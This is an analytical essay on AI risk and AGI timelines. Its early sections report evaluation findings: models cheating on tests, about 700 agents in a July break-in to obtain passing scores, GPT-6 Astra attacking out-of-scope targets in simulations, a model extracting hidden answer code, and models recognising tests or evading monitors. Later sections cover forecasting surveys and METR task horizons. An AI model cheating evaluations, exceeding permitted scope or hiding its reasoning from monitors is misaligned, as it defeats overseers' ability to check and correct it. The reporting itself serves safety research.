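Their tasks also had clear right answers, so the measure matched the purpose. The researchers point out that if the training objective is wrong, the systematic error it causes could dominate as other kinds of error shrink. Reward hacking is a systematic error of this type. In July 2026 about 700 agents joined an attack to get a passing score, and random variation alone would not have led so many to act the same way.

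### Newer models compared with older ones

Laboratory experiments on old or small models can't say how often the newest ones misbehave. AISI has looked for cheating in its own tests, where models have to break into simulated systems within set rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures:

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
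|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it cheated without being prompted to, and concluded that the details of training had a large effect. An automated monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. AISI also warned that the consequences (L in the worked example) could grow even if the rate (p) stays the same, because a more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

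A later AISI comparison found a steep increase in attacks on software outside the permitted scope. The institute put three OpenAI models in simulations of difficult security tests. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such activity, and the attacks touched no real systems.

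A completed attack requires both readiness to break the rules and the skill to succeed, so this figure combines two of the four factors. Part of the increase may come from skill the older models lacked. AISI also acknowledged a weakness in the test, which is that Astra often noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and might behave differently if it believed the targets were real.

OpenAI's own tests of the same two models give the opposite result. In simulated office work, where agents could make unauthorised purchases or leak data, Astra caused far fewer unwanted outcomes than Sol. OpenAI also imitated the conditions of the July break-in by giving each model extremely hard security tasks and planting an easier target that was off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in more than half the runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI said it had not built training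 tasks to match this test, though its training penalised cheating in general.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | OpenAI |
| Unwanted outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% | OpenAI |
| Looked for a way round a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% | OpenAI |
| Attacked the planted, off-limits target | 55.4% | 0% | OpenAI |
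| Completed an attack outside the permitted scope | 6.3% | 29.2% | AISI, via Help Net Security |

OpenAI has an interest in favourable results, but its figures shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, because it also published the failures that remained and unfavourable early findings from AISI. A more capable model can also infer more accurately what its user wants, and developers can train a new model to avoid the faults of the last one. If that training works, capability and good behaviour could improve together.

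AISI's early findings help explain why the tests disagree. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra seems to follow clear prohibitions well but sometimes acts as if anything the instructions don't mention is allowed. OpenAI noticed the same pattern in coding tasks, where misbehaviour generally came from eagerness to finish the job and from assuming that anything not clearly forbidden was allowed.

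Agents that obeyed explicit instructions better would therefore avoid many failures, but only those that somebody thought to forbid. Leveson and Turner's warning about faulty requirements also applies here, because people who give an agent a new kind of work can't list in advance everything it mustn't do. As agents take on longer and more varied work, they will meet more situations that their instructions don't cover.

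AI systems may also help correct such failures. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that do alignment research, had mitigated all ten of their target failures. If that result holds more widely, the capability that makes failures more dangerous would also help correct them faster. This is probably the most hopeful evidence against premise 2. But the target failures had already been identified, and mitigating a failure doesn't always mean removing it. AISI called detecting new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question", as Help Net Security reported.

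None of these results supports a general rule that more capable models fail more often. The failure rate depends heavily on training and the situation. The evidence for premise 2 is stronger on the other factors, because people can run far more copies of a useful system, and each copy can reach further than its predecessors could. Total harm would rise unless the error rate and the losses that remain fell faster than use and reach grew.

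### A system that can anticipate its correction

When developers notice a failure in a model, they usually change its training and then test whether the failure is gone. The test is reliable only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. If a model can detect tests, it might pass because the failure is gone or because it behaves better when it detects one.

Suppose that a properly repaired model passes every test, and that a model that is still faulty passes each test with probability s. If the tests are independent, every pass multiplies the odds that the repair is real by 1/s. When s is 0.5, ten passes multiply the odds by 1,024. If the faulty model nearly always recognises a test, so that s is 0.99, ten passes multiply the odds by only about 1.1, and the developers learn almost nothing about whether the repair worked.

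Models are getting better at recognising tests, or at least mention them more often. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in about half of its samples when Astra reasoned at full length. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model showed awareness of tests so often and the testing lasted only three days.

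OpenAI partly addressed this by counting only the coding tasks in which neither model mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model may also respond to clues that it never mentions, and Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to this than Sol's. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors, mostly in tests where OpenAI had pushed it to try.

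The best argument for expecting corrections to keep working comes from an OpenAI researcher, giving his own opinions in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. He describes the failures of present models as "bounded misalignment". A model may misread a task or cheat at it, but its actions still relate to the task, and it doesn't pretend to do one job while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Copies can therefore monitor one another with little risk of conspiring. He notes that models can already carry out long, difficult plans without showing this kind of scheming. If it does emerge, monitoring throughout training should make developers more likely to catch it before the model is good at hiding it.

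His argument assumes that the ability to conceal will develop gradually enough for somebody to notice. Pan and colleagues' agents changed their behaviour abruptly at certain sizes, which is a reason for caution, though a simulated car is very different from an AGI. He accepts that more capable systems could begin to scheme. He also expects that, once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, misalignment will either shrink or grow from one to the next, because staying the same would require an unlikely balance. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink but thinks they have not yet shown that they can.

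No experiment on present systems can settle whether he is right. Researchers can instruct a model to hide a fault, as OpenAI did, but then they know what it is hiding and roughly where to look. A real trial would need a system that can anticipate the correction without being told to, but the correction would already have to work by the time such a system existed.

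## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how good have their forecasts been?

Large groups of forecasters give median dates between 2032 and 2050 for something close to AGI, though one wording of the question produced a median of almost 2100. Nobody can score these forecasts until AGI arrives, but forecasters have a record on smaller questions, such as how soon an AI system would solve a set of hard maths problems. In the past two years, they mostly expected slower progress than occurred.

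### How people make these forecasts

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey, and 2042 in the December 2024 survey, whose result AI Impacts published only in September 2026.

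The samples are large, with 1,580 people in the latest round and 2,778 in the one before, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but it is less clear whom they represent. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest round, and about one person in ten answered. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues that AI Impacts drew on. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth in AI than the company staff. A survey with more company staff might therefore have given an earlier date.

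The headline year also depends on how analysts process the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%. The average is 40% but the median is 20%, so the analyst's choice between them can shift the headline year.

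The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks the same people new questions over three years, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people who predicted geopolitical events unusually well in earlier tournaments. Many of the questions will have an answer within a year or two, so the institute can check how accurate the forecasts were.

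The AGI question is harder to settle because nobody has the authority to announce that AGI has arrived. Asking whether most panellists will agree that it has arrived gives the question a clear answer, but forecasters are then predicting other people's opinions. An earlier LEAP question about how fast AI would progress led to confusion between predicting what panellists would say and estimating the probability that something will happen. Readers objected that these are different, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, according to updates to its *Introducing LEAP*.

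On the website Metaculus, anyone can make a forecast and revise it at any time, and the site combines the answers. Its question about the first general AI system requires a single system to pass several tests, including one involving robotics and a two-hour conversation with judges trying to tell it from a person. In March 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave a median of September 2032, according to a copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. By late July the median was October 2032. An earlier copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed April 2030, with half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038.

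Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small prediction market with the same criteria, gives 2036. Part of the difference is that Manifold reports an average year, and a modest chance of a very late date can make an average several years later while hardly changing the median.

| Who answered | What has to happen | Date asked | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 2047 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
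| AI researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 | Portfolio |
| AI researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2098 | Portfolio |
| LEAP experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
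| LEAP superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus users | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and several other tests | March 2026 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |

Some forecasters calculate a date instead of asking people for one. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using several guesses, one of which was based on the computing capacity of the human brain. She then estimated how fast the available computation was growing, counting better algorithms as extra computation. If AGI needs N times as much as developers have now, and the supply grows g-fold each year, the wait in years is

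t = log N / log g

Suppose N is ten million. If the supply of computation triples every year, the wait is about 15 years, but if it grows sixfold the wait is only nine. Even a large error in N changes the wait fairly little. If AGI needs a hundred times more computation than that, the wait with yearly tripling is about four years longer.

Cotra's median forecast was originally in the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten praises most of her assumptions but calls the original date no longer plausible. That verdict may be right, but it is based on newer data and opinions rather than an observed failure, since the 2050s have not arrived.

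### How far the wording moves the date

In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence) and when they will be able to do every occupation (full automation of labour). Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two answers should be nearly the same. The definitions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) imply that full automation becomes possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but researchers put it 69 years later in that survey and 56 years later in the newest one.

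*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different participants, so no individual had to notice the conflict. The AI Impacts researchers say they don't know why the gap is so wide. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as also requiring businesses to adopt the machines. Adoption can't be the whole explanation, since the question was about when machines could do the jobs, whether or not anyone used them. Perhaps people asked about occupations think of the hardest case, such as a priest or a nursery teacher, while people asked about tasks think of what computers already do well.

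Even when the definition stays the same, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some researchers how likely an event is by a given year, and asks others for the year in which the event reaches a given probability. Sarma and colleagues report that this kind of framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

The high-level machine intelligence date is the more useful of the two for judging how near AGI is. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work, which makes it a higher bar than AGI, so the same researchers might date AGI somewhat earlier. But people whose answers change by decades depending on the wording probably don't have settled beliefs about the date, so 2042 shouldn't be treated as accurate to within a few years.

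Forecasts are much earlier when the definition of AGI is less demanding. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% thought that such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% expected one in three to five years. The median respondent was in this last group, which puts the date between 2029 and 2031. The sample is small, so the poll shouldn't outweigh AI Impacts' surveys, but it does show that researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists.

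Conditional medians are also awkward to turn into plain probabilities. The LEAP experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but that figure comes from multiplying two medians, and the expert with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Take an invented panel of three:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
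|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The median answers in the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median overall chance is only 28.5%. The real panel is much larger, and its error could be smaller or in the opposite direction, so 40% is a fair rough estimate. Calculating the exact figure would require the individual answers.

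### Forecasts that reality has tested

Early forecasts predicted human-level AI much too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who points to 2012 research that found experts no better than other people at predicting AI over the long run. This is a good reason to distrust any single confident date, but it doesn't show that today's forecasters make the same mistake, since they have much more evidence about how AI systems improve.

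Later expert forecasts moved in both directions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median answer gave an even chance of machines that could do most human jobs by some time between 2040 and 2050. Under AI Impacts' stricter definition, the forecast date was 2061 in 2016 and did not move up to 2042 until the December 2024 survey.

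A forecaster who learns only that AGI hasn't arrived yet should move her median later, as the invented forecaster with a median of 2045 had to do. Over eight years, the researchers instead moved theirs 19 years earlier, so events must have surprised them a great deal. Forecasters who react properly to news also shouldn't be able to predict which way their median will move next, because if they could, they would move it at once. Three moves in the same direction therefore suggest that the researchers were slow to react, although each survey reached a different group of people and the first move shifted the median by only two years.

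Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he scored his own forecasts too and reported his misses. In the table below, FrontierMath is a set of very difficult maths problems, LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming, and *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project’s scenario of very fast AI progress.

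| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
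| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than those of most other panellists but still far too low. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it slightly. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three had results within the range he gave and two had results above it.

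He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misjudged how scores rise from a low base. Someone who has seen a score rise from 2% to 4% may expect another two-point gain when it reaches 10%, which would take it to 12%, but if the score is doubling, the next result is 20%.

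The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, similarly reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest its panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panellists do not seem to have changed their broader views much in response. When the institute asked them again in 2026 how important a technology AI would turn out to be, 74% gave an answer within one point of their first.

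Across 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI, the Metaculus community's Brier score was 0.207. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The forecasts were therefore informative but far from reliable, and none of the 64 questions concerned an event as distant or as unusual as the arrival of AGI.

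### What surprises on benchmarks say about AGI

Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks may also be expecting AGI too late. A researcher who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 and expected slower progress than followed should, if consistent, give an earlier date today. But several things limit how much earlier that date should be.

Todd's misses may not be independent evidence. If the faster pace of progress since 2024 raised scores in both maths and programming, a forecaster who misjudged that pace would miss on every test, and ten such misses would be little more informative than two. The misses also all come from one 18-month period, during which the pace happened to continue.

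Todd reports that the researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, twelve years after their date for machines that do every task better than people. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still need years to solve a problem that has defeated them all. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems. Mathematicians have yet to validate it, which could take years, but AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

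If the solution holds up, a milestone that researchers expected after human-level AI arrived 28 years early, in systems that still can't do most people's jobs. This could mean that AGI is much nearer than the researchers thought. It could equally mean that they were wrong about which abilities come last, and that success in maths is a poorer guide to the rest of human work than it seemed. The record alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so a benchmark surprise is weaker evidence about AGI than it looks.

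Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real jobs messy because, as Naam points out, they need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Forecasts about the wider economy have a different record. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and they were right. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, published in November 2026, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were correct, then asks why the growth and job losses have not followed. Slow adoption could be the reason, in which case the missing effects are weak evidence about what AI can do. The systems could also still lack something that most jobs need. The LEAP definition of AGI is about replacing professionals at a competitive cost, so workplace evidence bears on it at least as directly as a maths score.

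### Should anyone believe the people who sell it?

Some leaders of the most advanced AI companies expected AGI within one to four years when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026. These dates are among the earliest, along with the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026, which depends heavily on AI speeding up AI research. The company leaders raise money on the promise of AGI. *The Economist*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims are made "with at least one eye on marketing". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that predictions of imminent AGI were badly wrong and made the companies rich, even when the people making them wanted to slow the companies down.

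One reason to listen to company leaders is that they know things outsiders don't, because they see models months before release and decide how much to spend on the next ones. Their recent forecasts have also been better than their reputation suggests. Todd found that developments they predicted within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Marcus's record isn't perfect either, since Todd notes that he dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that anticipated the progress in maths.

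Todd found that events took up to three times as long as the leaders said, but measured that delay on claims about the next few months, many of which concerned products that the companies were already building. The same correction may not work for longer forecasts, because a leader can have a good idea of what his company will release in the spring and still be guessing about when AGI will arrive. If it did work, the leaders' one to four years would become one to twelve, and AGI would arrive by about 2038. Their dates deserve some weight as evidence that AGI might come soon, but much less as evidence that it will.

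Other forecasters have incentives too, though different ones. Academics may be slow to accept that companies have overtaken them, and people who work on AI risk have reasons to conclude that the risk is near. But neither group earns billions from forecasting an early date, so their forecasts need less correction for self-interest.

### Do the methods confirm one another?

Surveys, prediction platforms and computation-based models have all moved towards earlier dates in recent years. Sarma and colleagues think this shift is more credible because the methods are independent. But they are only partly independent, since researchers, forecasters and modellers follow the same news and read each other's work. For example, the biggest jump in AI Impacts' series came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, which all three groups knew about. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they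 were reacting to the same event than if they had reached their conclusions separately.

The RAND review finds weaknesses in every method. Survey results depend on how AGI is defined and how the questions are framed. Prediction platforms have too few settled questions about AGI to show whether their probabilities are well calibrated, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Few outsiders have tested the assumptions in computation-based models, though these models influence policy and investment. Benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and some AI models have seen the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting bodies to be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

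Language models drafted most of their review, and the researchers then checked and revised it. They finished before AI Impacts released its newest survey and before Todd scored the forecasts. These limits don't make their criticisms wrong, and the 69-year gap in AI Impacts' survey supports their criticism about wording.

Forecasters are more confident about some inputs to their forecasts. The supply of computing power follows from the economics of hardware, and investors who pay for data centres lose money if they are wrong. But better inputs may not make forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. They propose that planners agree in advance on signs that would make it less plausible that AGI is far off, such as an AI system that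 can complete a software project lasting several weeks without help.

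## What does the growing length of AI tasks say about how near AGI is?

The sign Sarma and colleagues propose is an AI system that completes a software project of several weeks without help. Researchers already measure something close to this. METR, two of whose staff investigated the July break-in, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It first found that this length doubled about every seven months, but lately the length has doubled about every four. If either pace continues, AI systems will complete year-long software tasks between 2028 and the early 2030s. Whether AGI would follow depends on how much other work resembles those tasks.

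### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do it, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation measures task length by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a task as quickly as they can, then averaging the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use experts' estimates instead.

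METR then gives an AI agent the same tasks, more than a hundred in all, and runs it six times on each. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, and k sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the chance is 80%. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours" and the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

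These hours describe how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. Even among tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's earlier set of tasks. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

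Length is a reasonable measure of difficulty because agents seem to have more trouble completing a long series of steps than doing any single step, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. METR therefore counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks. A long task is one that nobody can easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

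### From four minutes to a working week

The first four horizons in this table come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, as reported in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
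| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, doubling about every six months. It then grew eighteenfold in the 14 months to Opus 4.6, doubling every three and a half months. The speedup was not obvious at first. Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 135 that year. He had seen fairly good arguments that the horizon might already have reached eight hours by then, but it hadn't.

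The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones. In February 2026, METR put Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme, and the figure fell to about 12 hours. Lee notes that the confidence interval still ran from 5 to 66 hours. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could do some of METR's hardest tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

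In a summary of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Reward hacking therefore affects the evidence about how near AGI is, as well as the danger from AGI.

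METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that task length doubles about every 3.6 months. If task length had doubled every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would have reached about 45 hours by September, so GPT-6 Astra's task length of a working week is close to the trend. The match is only rough, because the 16-hour figure was a minimum and METR had changed the tasks.

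### Extending the line

If the horizon is h now and doubles every D months, it will reach a target length T in

months = D × log₂(T/h)

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings. The table starts from March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Reaches 2,000 hours if it doubles every four months | Reaches 2,000 hours if it doubles every seven months |
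|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 37 months (April 2029) | 65 months (August 2031) |

The project of several weeks would come much sooner. Starting from a 40-hour working week in September 2026, task length would need to double twice to reach four weeks, so at the faster pace an AI system would have an even chance of completing a project of that length by about May 2027.

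Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the projected date of the year-long task by 9 to 16 months. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar that reveals little about reliability, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR says it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure a 99% horizon. The fitted curve gives a rough estimate. If Mythos Preview's horizons were exactly 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, then k is about 0.84 and the 99% horizon is around four minutes. Reaching a year from there would take nearly 15 doublings, until early 2031 at the faster pace or late 2034 at the slower one. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. If it is right, requiring the reliability Marcus wants would delay the date by a few years.

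The projected date depends less on the starting horizon than on the doubling time. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, but that is under four doublings, or about 15 months at the faster pace. Small changes in the doubling time add up. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, seven doublings take 21 months, compared with 28 at a constant pace. If each takes 10% longer, they take 38 months.

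Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete could slow down or speed up. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by scoring its attempts. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimates progress at Anthropic has run at about twice its earlier pace since October 2025, mostly because of AI.

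### Has progress really sped up?

METR's series has few points, so it is easy to see a bend that isn't there. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of progress. One was the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and another was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The researchers built the other two, one from several maths benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems.

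The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to only the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test. This penalises curves that fit past data closely but predict badly.

The ECI, METR's horizon and the maths index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line worked best.

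A pair of straight lines means that progress sped up once and then held its new pace, which supports extrapolating with a constant doubling time of about four months. The support is weak, because some curves that keep getting steeper fit individual measures almost as well. The result may also not apply to most kinds of work. The three measures on which progress sped up mainly cover programming and maths, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. The study found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, limits that developers haven't focused on. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed an acceleration there.

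The ECI has kept rising since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is about 15 points a year. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024.

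Among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to a gain of about five ECI points. If ECI scores rise 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. At 16.4 points a year, it would double every 3.7 months. These estimates only partly confirm METR's trend, because the five-point rule comes from METR's own results.

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of ability. A straight line on the ECI therefore doesn't prove that ability grows steadily. Hours are easier to understand than ECI points, but the step from one hour to two may be much harder or easier than the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Someone who can manage a six-month project may need to learn little more to manage a year-long one. If AI systems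 are similar, the last doublings could come quickly.

### Shorter horizons on real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, an essay of 21 November 2026, Naam estimated the 80% horizon on actual research tasks at 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. He calculated that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and argued that the gap is growing.

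Naam's ratios imply benchmark horizons of about 8.8 hours and 6.2 hours. He derived these horizons from ECI scores with the five-point rule, and nobody measured them on METR's tasks. The real-work horizons are 12 and 21 times shorter than the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for Mythos Preview. That comparison understates the gap, because the models OpenAI was using by October were newer and probably better. The gap is large on either calculation, but the exact ratio depends on an extrapolation.

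OpenAI's own data provide a check on the 16-minute figure. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and for those that would take four to eight. The horizons in the last two rows below come from treating these as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through the two points.

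| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

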